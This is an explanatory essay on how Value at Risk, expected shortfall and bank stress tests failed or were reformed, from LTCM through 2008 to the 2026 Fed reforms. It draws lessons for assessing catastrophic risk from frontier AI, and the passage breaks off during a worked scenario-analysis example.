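# Lessons from financial risk management failures for assessing frontier AI risk

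## Value at Risk and its failures, from Long-Term Capital Management to 2008

Financial risk management is the practice of estimating how much a bank or fund could lose and keeping that amount within what the firm can bear. People who assess frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) draw methods and warnings from it. They have to judge catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of widespread, severe harm, such as millions of deaths, up to human extinction, before any such event has happened. Banks had an easier task because they had daily prices and decades of records, yet the measure they relied on most, Value at Risk, failed them badly in 1998 and again in 2007 and 2008.

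### How Value at Risk works

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio has a set probability of not exceeding over a set period. In *Risk Management Failures* (2008), the economist René Stulz gives the example of a firm with a one-day 95% VaR of $150 million. If the estimate is right, the firm has a 5% chance of losing more than that over the next day. VaR is a quantile of the loss L. At confidence level α, it is the smallest number ℓ for which the probability that L exceeds ℓ is at most 1 − α. A bank with a correct 99% one-day VaR should see a bigger loss on two or three trading days a year, but VaR does not specify how much bigger.

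*An evaluation and comparison of Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Burdorf and van Vuuren, 2018) compares the three usual ways of calculating Value at Risk. The variance-covariance method assumes that returns follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. An analyst estimates from past prices how much each holding fluctuates and how closely the holdings move together, combines these into one standard deviation for the portfolio, and multiplies it by 2.33 to get the 99% figure. Historical simulation assumes no particular curve. The analyst applies the price changes from each of, say, the last 500 days to today's holdings, ranks the 500 results and takes the fifth-largest loss. In a Monte Carlo calculation, a computer draws thousands of hypothetical days from a distribution chosen by the analyst, revalues the portfolio on each and ranks the losses in the same way. This method suits options and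 other contracts whose value does not change in proportion to prices. All three methods normally start from past data, so a kind of loss that never occurred in the chosen period has little or no effect on the result.

VaR spread quickly in the 1990s. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its own VaR method, and the market data needed to use it, for free. Two years later the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets capital standards for international banks, let banks use their own models to calculate their capital buffer against trading losses. This buffer is shareholders' money that a bank must keep to absorb losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. The law professor James Fanto explains in *Anticipating the Unthinkable* (2009) that the models had to meet a 99% confidence level over ten days. The committee multiplied the result by at least three as a margin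 for error. Even so, a lower VaR now meant a smaller buffer and more room to borrow, which gave every trading desk a reason to prefer assets with a low VaR.

### A worked example

A $100 million portfolio whose daily return averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million, has a 99% one-day VaR of $2.33 million if returns follow a normal curve. A Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom has fatter tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under the normal curve. Its 99% point is 4.54 and its standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73. Rescaled to the same $1 million standard deviation, it gives a VaR of 4.54 ÷ 1.73, or about $2.62 million. This is about an eighth higher than the normal figure, a difference that would worry few risk committees.

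Further out, the two curves give very different frequencies. The normal-curve frequencies below come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008), which assumes 250 trading days a year. The other column applies the same arithmetic to the Student t curve.

| Daily loss of at least | Normal curve: once in | Student t curve: once in |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million (3 standard deviations) | 3 years | 7 months |
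| $5 million (5) | 13,900 years | 2.5 years |
| $10 million (10) | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| $25 million (25) | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

Backtesting, which compares a risk measure's past predictions with the losses that followed, is a poor way to find out which curve is right. If the Student t curve is the true one, a bank using the normal VaR of $2.33 million will see about 3.4 breaches a year instead of the expected 2.5. A year or two of data is too little to tell those rates apart. Stulz gives a more extreme case, in which a firm with a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million exceeds it once in 100 days and loses $10 billion on that day. By every standard test that counts breaches, the firm's risk management would be excellent. Such tests can detect almost none of the tail risk, which is the risk of rare outcomes far worse than the usual range.

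### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Former Salomon Brothers traders and two future winners of the Nobel prize in economics started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar securities would converge, so it bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make many large ones. According to Stulz, the fund lost money in only eight months between March 1994 and December 1997, and its worst monthly loss was 2.9%.

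*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a panel of US financial regulators, gives figures for the fund's leverage. At the end of 1997 the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. By 31 August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year and about 54 times its remaining capital.

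On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the ruble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world sold assets that looked risky or hard to trade and bought the safest bonds, and the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow widened in one market after another. The fund had $4.1 billion in capital at the end of July and lost $1.8 billion of it in August. It kept losing money in September, and on the 23rd fourteen of the firms that had lent to LTCM or traded with it agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but contributed no money.

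*Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) attributes the severe underestimate of risk by the fund's models to reliance on short-term history and to concentration of risk. The short history matters most for correlations. A hundred equal, uncorrelated bets together have only ten times the standard deviation of one bet, because gains and losses mostly cancel. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.3, the combined standard deviation is about 55 times that of one bet. LTCM's trades were spread over many countries and markets and looked nearly unrelated in data from calm periods, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets pointed out that they were variations on a single bet that the gaps between safe and risky assets, or between easy- and hard-to-sell ones, would shrink.

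LTCM's size made things worse. Some of its futures positions amounted to well over 10% of all outstanding contracts in their market, so it could not sell quickly without pushing prices further against itself. Other firms were also in the same trades. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the best-known critic of VaR, writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that at least sixty people with finance doctorates "blew up" in that period on similar trades with identical risk methods. When many firms hold the same positions and all have to sell, each firm's sales lower prices and add to the others' losses. A model that assumes prices don't respond to what the firm does leaves this out.

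Taleb also reports hearing two LTCM partners defend themselves against the charge of incompetence by calling the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations from the average. He answers with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. For example, suppose someone is 99.9999% sure that the normal curve is right and gives the remaining one chance in a million to the Student t curve. A ten-sigma loss has a probability of 1 in 130 sextillion under the normal curve and about 1 in 4,800 under the Student t. After seeing such a loss, that person should give the normal curve about one chance in 28 trillion of being right. A reported ten-sigma loss is therefore strong evidence that the sigma, or the curve behind it, was wrong. The same argument works with any alternative curve that makes the loss unlikely rather than practically impossible.

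### The banks in 2007 and 2008

Regulators kept VaR in capital rules after 1998, and banks kept using it internally. When the market for US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) broke down in the summer of 2007, losses exceeded VaR estimates too often to be consistent with the models. The trade magazine Risk collected some of the counts of these breaches for the third quarter in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*.

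| Firm | Confidence level | Breaches expected in a quarter | Breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

Lehman's count, in the last row, was what a perfectly calibrated model would produce, yet the firm was bankrupt a year later. A later article in the same magazine, *Exceptions to the rule*, concludes that VaR breaches could not be used to predict which banks would fail or nearly fail.

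After reporting no breaches since 1998, UBS had 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern across a number of large banks, whose VaR figures were highly conservative before the crisis but had too many breaches, clustered together, during it. Breaches of a sound model should fall at random, and a cluster means that the model adjusts too slowly when conditions change. The two economists also fitted simpler statistical models, called GARCH models, to the banks' own trading revenues. These models raise their estimate of volatility soon after large moves, and they had fewer breaches in the crisis and no clusters, so part of the failure could have been fixed with existing tools. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the study past the crisis and found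 the banks' figures too conservative once more.

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, explained a 27% fall in one of the firm's hedge funds since the start of the year by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues calculated that, under a normal distribution, a single such day would come once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, which makes it about as likely as winning the UK National Lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They dismiss the objection that real losses have fat tails, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference. That dismissal seems too quick, because under the Student t curve above, a 25-sigma day comes once in 295 years, which is rare but conceivable. The run of several days is harder to explain, since even on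 that curve two in a row would come about once in 22 million years if the days were independent. More likely, Goldman was dividing the losses of a violent August by a standard deviation from calmer months, so the figure of 25 mainly reflected an out-of-date estimate of volatility.

Breaches on trading days were a small part of the damage. Schoolman (2009), in *Risk Disclosures and the Credit Crisis*, divided three firms' cumulative write-downs by their average daily VaR in 2008 and got 44 for Goldman Sachs, 204 for JPMorgan and 376 for Citigroup. The comparison is loose, because daily VaR estimates one day's trading losses, while the write-downs built up over two years across the whole bank. But it gives a sense of how small the published VaR figures were relative to the banks' eventual losses.

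UBS is an example of how the gap could arise inside one firm. It wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, and in April 2008 it published a report to its shareholders on the causes. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's account in all relevant respects. About half of the loss came from the "super senior" slices of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Banks created CDOs by pooling mortgage bonds and sold them in slices, with the lowest slice absorbing losses first. The super senior slice was at the top. It was rated AAA and paid very little interest, so buyers were scarce. UBS kept the super senior slices of its own CDOs and bought more from third parties. The shareholder report, as quoted by the financial journalist Felix Salmon in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, put the bank's total holding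 at $50 billion, including $20.8 billion bought from third parties.

Almost none of this showed up in UBS's VaR. The bank's risk staff relied on the AAA rating, as if a slice of a mortgage CDO would behave like an AAA corporate or government bond. Traders had also bought protection on part of the holding. Some of this protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, yet the bank counted the positions as hedged and dropped them from reports to senior management, which listed only net amounts. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff regarded the super-senior slices as "VaR neutral", and that the bank had not capped the face value of such holdings for most business lines. With a VaR near zero, the slices needed little capital and used little of the desk's limit. UBS was still adding to them in the second quarter of 2007. Its stress tests (estimates of the losses a firm would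 suffer in a specified severe scenario) did not help either, because staff had rejected the harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compares eleven large banks and securities firms, using a questionnaire and meetings that regulators from five countries held with the firms' managers in November 2007. Some of the firms that did better had spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still affordable. They distrusted the rating agencies and made their own valuations of the securities. When no market price existed, some made their traders sell part of a position to find one. They also used several measures of risk at once, including plain face value, which requires no assumptions about correlation or liquidity. The firms that did worse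 relied on one or a few measures and did not question what went into them.

The supervisors judged the practices already knowing the outcomes, covered few firms, and stopped at the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis. Their finding on VaR is more reliable because it rests on the firms' own recalculations. When firms used fresh data from the turmoil, VaR rose by 30% to 80% at most of them. That is a useful correction for an ordinary trading book, but a VaR that was close to zero would remain close to zero.

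### Models or managers

Critics had warned of this for years. The New York Times (2009) reported that Taleb called VaR "a fraud". It also quoted the hedge fund manager David Einhorn, who compared VaR to an air bag that works all the time except in a crash, and said it could be catastrophic if it gave senior managers and regulators a false sense of security. Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, had argued since the early 2000s that statistics from calm markets are a poor guide to crises, whichever probability distribution is used, because prices depend on how traders behave and traders behave differently in a crisis. If he is right, using a longer data window or a distribution with fatter tails helps only up to a point.

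The rival explanation, that people misused adequate tools, fits the best-documented cases badly if it means that bankers knowingly gambled for bonuses. Incentives to take more risk did exist. Traders usually share in profits and do not repay losses, so, as Stulz notes, a trader can raise his expected pay by taking risks the firm does not monitor. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets observed that LTCM's partners had a reason to borrow more because they wanted to maximize returns and management fees on each dollar of capital. But the partners also had almost $2 billion in their own fund at the start of 1998. At UBS, managers and risk controllers trusted their systems. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the managers had consciously taken on incalculable risks for higher bonuses, or that the controllers had recognised the danger and looked away.

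The UBS case suggests that the two explanations are hard to separate. Misjudging the riskiness of one asset would have cost the bank little if it had held little of that asset. But UBS used VaR to set risk limits as well as to measure risk, so the mistake left the CDO desk free to expand its position almost without limit, and the desk did so under pressure to catch up with competitors. Even without dishonesty, a firm that caps the risk it measures and rewards profit from everything else will tend to build its largest positions where its risk measure is wrong.

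Stulz argues that a large loss does not by itself show that risk management failed, though both camps assume it does. If LTCM's managers had known that they faced exactly a 99% chance of earning 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%, their expected return would have been 24.05%, and many investors would gladly have taken the gamble. Had the fund then lost 70%, its risk managers would still have measured the risk correctly, and its partners would have understood the gamble they took. For Stulz, risk management fails when a firm mismeasures known risks, overlooks others, does not inform its leaders of the risks, monitors or manages them badly, or uses the wrong risk measure. UBS made most of these mistakes. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, agrees that flawless risk management does not rule out big losses, but still finds that the events of 2007 and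 2008 exposed serious deficiencies in the models.

Stulz goes too far in claiming that the 70% loss in his example, because it happened only once, can teach us nothing about whether its true probability was 1% or 25%. If it was 25%, he says, the expected return was only 1.25% and the fund should never have made the trades. A loss of that size is 25 times as likely under the 25% assumption as under the 1% assumption, so an investor who began by thinking the 1% figure ten times as credible as the 25% figure should end up thinking it less than half as credible. One disaster is strong evidence, though well short of proof, and it is stronger the smaller the probability the firm had claimed, which is Taleb's point about the ten-sigma excuse.

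Stulz's practical conclusion is close to that of the critics. A bank that aims for an AA credit rating in effect aims to default less than once in a thousand years, but financial crises happen far more often. Past data cannot give a precise probability of a crisis, so a very low estimate may be a bad one. He advises firms to work through scenarios for every credible crisis, even those they believe are extremely unlikely.

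## Expected shortfall and stress tests since 2009

After the crisis, regulators set out to replace VaR with expected shortfall in the rules on trading losses, because expected shortfall accounts for the size of losses beyond VaR. They also required large banks to undergo regular stress tests, which do not depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

### How expected shortfall works

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) set out the theory before the crisis. It lists four properties that any measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". If one portfolio always loses at least as much as another, its measured risk must be at least as high. Doubling every position must double the risk, and adding a sum of cash must lower the risk by that sum. The risk of two portfolios held together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.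 VaR lacks this last property, known as subadditivity.

Suppose two $100 bonds default independently, and each has a 4% chance of total loss. The 95% VaR of either bond is zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 95% VaR of holding both is $100. An investor with $200 who wanted the lowest VaR would put all of it into one bond.

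Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. At confidence level α, it is the average of VaR over all levels from α up to 1:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

For one bond, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which it defaults and 1% in which it doesn't, so the average loss is $80. For the pair, the worst 5% consist of the 0.16% in which both bonds default and 4.84% in which only one does. The average loss is (0.16 × $200 + 4.84 × $100) ÷ 5, or $103.20, well below the $160 total for the two bonds measured separately.

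| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in one bond | $0 | $80 |
| $200 in one bond | $0 | $160 |
| $100 in each of two bonds | $100 | $103.20 |

*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) points out that the exact wording of the definition matters when losses come in jumps. Averaging all losses equal to or greater than VaR gives $4 for one bond and about $102 for the pair, which again violates subadditivity. The Basel Committee's glossary, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), defines ES as the average of losses exceeding VaR. Taken literally, that gives $100 for one bond and $200 for the pair, with no credit for diversification. The definitions agree when losses vary smoothly.

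If a risk measure is subadditive, a bank can give each trading desk a risk limit and know that its total risk will not exceed the sum of the limits. David Heath, one of the four mathematicians who wrote the 1999 paper, complained in a talk of the same title that VaR does not allow a firm to divide up its risk limits in this way. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) called talk of non-coherent risk measures "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature".

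This criticism of VaR is too harsh for an ordinary portfolio of shares. Under a normal distribution, VaR at these levels is always subadditive, and *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* criticizes textbooks for using normal-distribution examples that make the property look general. The problem arises with assets that nearly always pay but very occasionally lose a great deal, such as the super-senior slices that UBS counted as almost free of risk.

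ES would have reflected the risk of such losses, but only in proportion to the probability the bank assigned to them, which was badly wrong. Suppose UBS had assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 30% of its $50 billion, and no loss otherwise. The 99% VaR would be zero. The 97.5% ES would be 0.0001 ÷ 0.025 × $15 billion, or $60 million, which is small for a bank of that size. With a 1-in-100 chance, the ES would be $6 billion.

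Artzner and colleagues also showed in the 1999 paper that every coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of scenarios, where a scenario assigns a probability to each outcome. For 95% ES, the set contains every scenario in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as in the model. For a single bond, the worst of these raises the chance of default from 4% to 80%, which gives the $80 in the table. A disaster that the model leaves out has probability zero in all of these scenarios, so ES cannot account for it.

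### The change in the Basel rules

Banks' losses from 2007 to 2009 showed that the market-risk rules did not ensure that banks could withstand severe market distress, according to an explanatory note from the BIS. In July 2009 the Basel Committee made quick fixes to the rules, including an extra VaR calculated from a period of crisis. It then began a longer review, and in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) it proposed replacing VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5%. The BIS text of the rules now requires daily ES calculations from banks that use their own models.

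Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% kept the new figure close to the old one for portfolios with normally distributed losses. Under a normal curve, 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33. For the previous section's $100 million portfolio, with its daily standard deviation of $1 million, the difference is about $10,000. Under the fat-tailed Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom, ES is about $2.91 million and VaR is $2.62 million. A bank therefore needs noticeably more capital only if its losses have fat tails, and the increase in this example is just 11%. If the committee had kept the 99% level for ES, the Student t figure would have been about $4.04 million.

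Other parts of the package may matter as much as the formula. Banks must calibrate ES to a period of market stress, which addresses the problem of relying on data from calm markets. The new rules also drop the assumption that a bank can exit any position within ten days, and set longer periods for assets that are harder to sell (committee summary, quoted in FindKnowDo's *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*). LTCM's positions would have looked much riskier under these longer periods.

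ES depends on the largest losses, where data are scarcest. In a year of 250 trading days, only about six fall in the worst 2.5%. Under the same Student t curve, the average of six such losses typically misses the true ES by about a quarter, even if the bank knows exactly where the worst 2.5% begins. The ES figures from the normal curve and the Student t curve also differ by about a quarter, so an analyst can hardly tell from a year of losses which curve is right. This makes ES harder to backtest than VaR. A supervisor can check VaR by counting breaches, but has to check ES by judging whether a handful of large losses were larger on average than the model predicted. Statisticians have devised tests for this, but the Basel rules still backtest banks' models by counting breaches of VaR.

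With very fat tails, ES is infinite. Suppose that, above some threshold, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to x to the power −a. If a is greater than 1, the average loss beyond the threshold is a/(a − 1) times the threshold, which is 1.5 times for an a of 3, 3 times for 1.5, and 11 times for 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite, although VaR is still finite. A bank would not see the infinite average directly, because the average of any finite set of losses is finite. Instead, its estimate of ES would never settle down and would jump with each new record loss.

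More than a decade after the committee's proposal, the change is still incomplete. In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version for the second time, to January 2027. A month later the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed delaying the part on banks' own models, which uses ES, to January 2028. US agencies proposed their version in March 2026, as the first of three capital proposals discussed in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, Reuters). The board scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

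### The stress test of 2009

The 2009 US stress test covered the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held about two thirds of the country's banking assets. In February of that year, investors did not know which of these companies were solvent, and few would supply new capital.

The supervisors began by writing a scenario in which the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next, and house prices fell by 22% and then by another 7%. Each bank estimated its losses on each type of loan and security under those conditions. The supervisors gave the banks ranges of plausible loss rates, compared the banks' estimates with one another and corrected them. The corrected estimates came to about $600 billion in losses over two years, with a higher loss rate on loans than in the worst years of the 1930s.

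The supervisors offset these losses with the income the banks would earn over the two years and the reserves they could use. They then compared each bank's remaining capital at the end of 2010 with a required minimum. Ten of the 19 banks fell short by a total of $75 billion, of which Bank of America needed $33.9 billion. On 7 May the supervisors published each bank's results and gave the ten until November to raise the money. The US Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not get from investors.

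Most of the ten raised the capital privately, and confidence in the banks began to return. The test's scenario was not extreme. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, which was higher than the test had assumed, though in 2010 it was lower than assumed. The Treasury's promise probably explains much of the recovery in confidence, since it meant that a bad result would lead to new capital and not to a run on the bank. Still, the published losses gave investors figures they could check against their own, which a VaR disclosure had never done. The Federal Reserve has run the test every year since 2011. Governor Lisa Cook, in her *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), credited it with making large banks more resilient and with flagging possible weaknesses well before they endangered the financial system.

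### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Silicon Valley Bank

The United States already had a stress test before the crisis, and it had failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. A 1992 law required their regulator to make them hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe mortgage defaults and large moves in interest rates. The regulator published the full model, including its equations and coefficients, and applied it from 2002. Both companies kept passing, but the government took control of them in September 2008 and by 2012 had put in about $187 billion to keep them solvent.

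W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found two main faults in the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015). The regulator never re-estimated the equations while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing fast, so the model predicted far too few defaults. The test's path for house prices was also too mild. Anyone could have fed newer data into the published model and seen the problem, but the companies had no reason to do so under the rule, because a correct model would have required them to hold more capital.

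Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, whose prices fell when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, and the bank had only about $16 billion in equity. More than 90% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

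The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank. Rules relaxed in 2019 gave growing banks a long transition period, so the bank would have had its first test in 2024. An earlier test would probably have missed the danger, because the severe scenarios of 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. When the bank's own models showed too much interest-rate risk, managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which lowered the measured risk. Supervision was also slow. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026), an independent review found that the split of authority between the Federal Reserve's board in Washington and the regional reserve banks had weakened supervision.

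A reverse stress test is meant to deal with badly chosen scenarios. It starts from the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it. Managers first define failure, for example as the point at which the bank can no longer pay depositors. They then look for combinations of losses and withdrawals that would bring the bank there, and for events that could produce them. Last, they judge which of these events are credible and what would prevent them. UK regulators have required such tests since 2010.

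A reverse stress test of Silicon Valley Bank would have been short. Its managers would have asked what could wipe out $16 billion of equity and found that a rise in interest rates could erase most of it. Then they would have asked what could force the bank to sell its bonds at a loss, and the obvious answer was a run by its uninsured depositors. They did not need to forecast interest rates to answer either question. But a reverse stress test finds only the routes to failure that its participants can think of, and managers can still dismiss an unwelcome one as unrealistic, as UBS's staff did with the harsher assumptions in their ordinary stress tests.

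### Should banks know the test in advance?

The US stress test sets capital requirements for large banks. The projected fall in a bank's capital ratio under the severe scenario determines its stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the minimum. Banks therefore have a strong interest in how the Federal Reserve calculates that fall, but for years the Fed kept important details of its models secret. In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would make the test more open. The banks' trade groups still sued, arguing that the law required the Fed to publish its models for public comment.

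In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models. As Banking Dive reported, Bowman argued that secrecy had left banks unable to plan their capital and could make capital requirements diverge from banks' actual risks. She also objected that requirements varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Another governor, Stephen Miran, said the test had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure would bring. This is a serious argument, because a secret model can also be wrong for years, and outsiders have little chance of finding the mistake.

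Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as head of supervision, voted against the plan. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicts that banks will move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and take out hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they could not maintain in a real crisis. If many banks do this, they will end up holding the same assets, which adds a danger the test does not measure because it leaves out contagion between large banks. Since banks will object only to the parts of the model that raise their capital requirements, years of public comment will tend to lower them. Barr also warns that a long yearly review would make the models slow to change.

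The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports this last warning better than the one about gaming. Frame and his co-authors traced the failure to a mild scenario and a model that nobody updated, and a secret test could have had both faults. The banks' incentives make gaming a reasonable prediction, and Barr noted that the proposal itself acknowledged there would be more of it without trying to estimate how much.

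Barr said that with the new models for credit, market and operational risk, the 2024 or 2025 test would have projected that banks would have about $115 billion more capital left after the scenario. The proposal also included a new model of bank income, which was expected to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates, which they have an incentive to make more optimistic.

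*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the reform on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr again opposed. The Federal Reserve will ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to Bao (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. When risk is rising, averaging makes the requirement lag, as VaR did in 2007. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets, the average is only 4% in the first year.

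Barr had made a similar objection in February, when the board froze existing buffers while it worked on the reform. His *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) argued that banks' requirements should reflect their latest risks. Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* reports that the 2026 test then showed the smallest fall in total capital since the Federal Reserve revised the system in 2020. This result alone is weak evidence that the banks were safer. The test may have been easier, since Barr had described the proposed 2026 scenario as at the low end of severity compared with earlier ones.

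Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set binding capital requirements, as FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* describes. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, also wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test and have a weaker claim to see the models in advance, and supervisors could try stranger scenarios. But supervisors would have to act on their findings without an automatic rule to back them up, and at Silicon Valley Bank they acted too slowly.

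## Koessler and Schuett's 2023 review and what AI companies adopted

By 2023, banks had spent fifteen years fixing their risk measures, while AI companies had no settled way to assess catastrophic risk. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) searched older industries for methods that could help companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does at least as well as people on a wide range of mental tasks.

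### How the review chose its techniques

Koessler and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), started from IEC 31010, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques. They added others from guidelines, textbooks and conversations with experts, covering finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They kept ten of the more than 100 techniques they collected.

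Koessler and Schuett dropped techniques that deal only with harm to the company itself or that neglect tail risks. They also dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, and many for predicting hardware failures, because they thought neither kind of failure was likely to cause an AI catastrophe for now. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that handle interactions between events, combine different people's knowledge and are forward-looking. They prioritized qualitative techniques because it is hard to estimate the probability of events that have never happened.

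Koessler and Schuett left out finance's own measures, value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES). The reason they give in the appendix is that both cover only financial losses. For VaR, they add that it neglects low-probability risks.

That reason describes how banks use ES, but the formula requires only amounts of harm and their probabilities, so harm can be measured in deaths instead of dollars. Suppose a company believes that releasing a model brings a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people within a year, and no deaths otherwise. The 99% VaR is zero, so the complaint about low-probability risks is fair, but the 99% ES is 0.0001 ÷ 0.01 × 10 million, or 100,000 deaths.

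The result is only as reliable as the assumed probability, as with UBS's super-senior slices, and there is no record of AI-caused pandemics from which to estimate that probability. ES would also add little here. When all the harm falls within the worst 1% of cases, the 99% ES is 100 times the expected number of deaths, so both measures rank risks in the same order. Missing data is therefore a better reason for leaving ES out, but it also counts against several techniques that Koessler and Schuett kept. One of these, cross-impact analysis, usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, which they rejected as a separate technique because it neglects low-probability risks.

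| Stage | Technique | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each |
| | Fishbone method | Work back from an unwanted event to its causes |
| | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort risks into categories and look for gaps |
| Analysing risks | Causal mapping | Draw how causes and consequences affect one another |
| | Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds |
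| | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the chance of the others |
| | Bow tie analysis | Map one event's causes and consequences, with the safeguards against each |
| | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways that a system's controls can fail, even if no single part breaks |
| Evaluating risks | Checklists | Answer set questions before a routine decision |
| | Risk matrices | Rate each risk by likelihood and severity |

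Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices most strongly.

### Three techniques applied to one risk

AI companies worry that somebody will use a model to make a dangerous pathogen. The figures in this example are invented.

In a scenario analysis, a team picks two forces outside its control. For an AI company, these could be whether rivals let anyone download models of similar ability, and whether firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. If rivals keep their models on their own servers and DNA sellers screen carefully, the main danger is a user who gets around the company's safeguards. If similar models are free to download and screening is patchy, those safeguards matter much less, and the company may achieve more by lobbying for better screening. The team writes a story for each of the four combinations and lists early signs that events are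 heading that way. Koessler and Schuett caution that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true. Of the ten techniques, this one is closest to a bank's stress test, but a US bank has to hold more capital after a bad result, while an AI company does not have to do anything.

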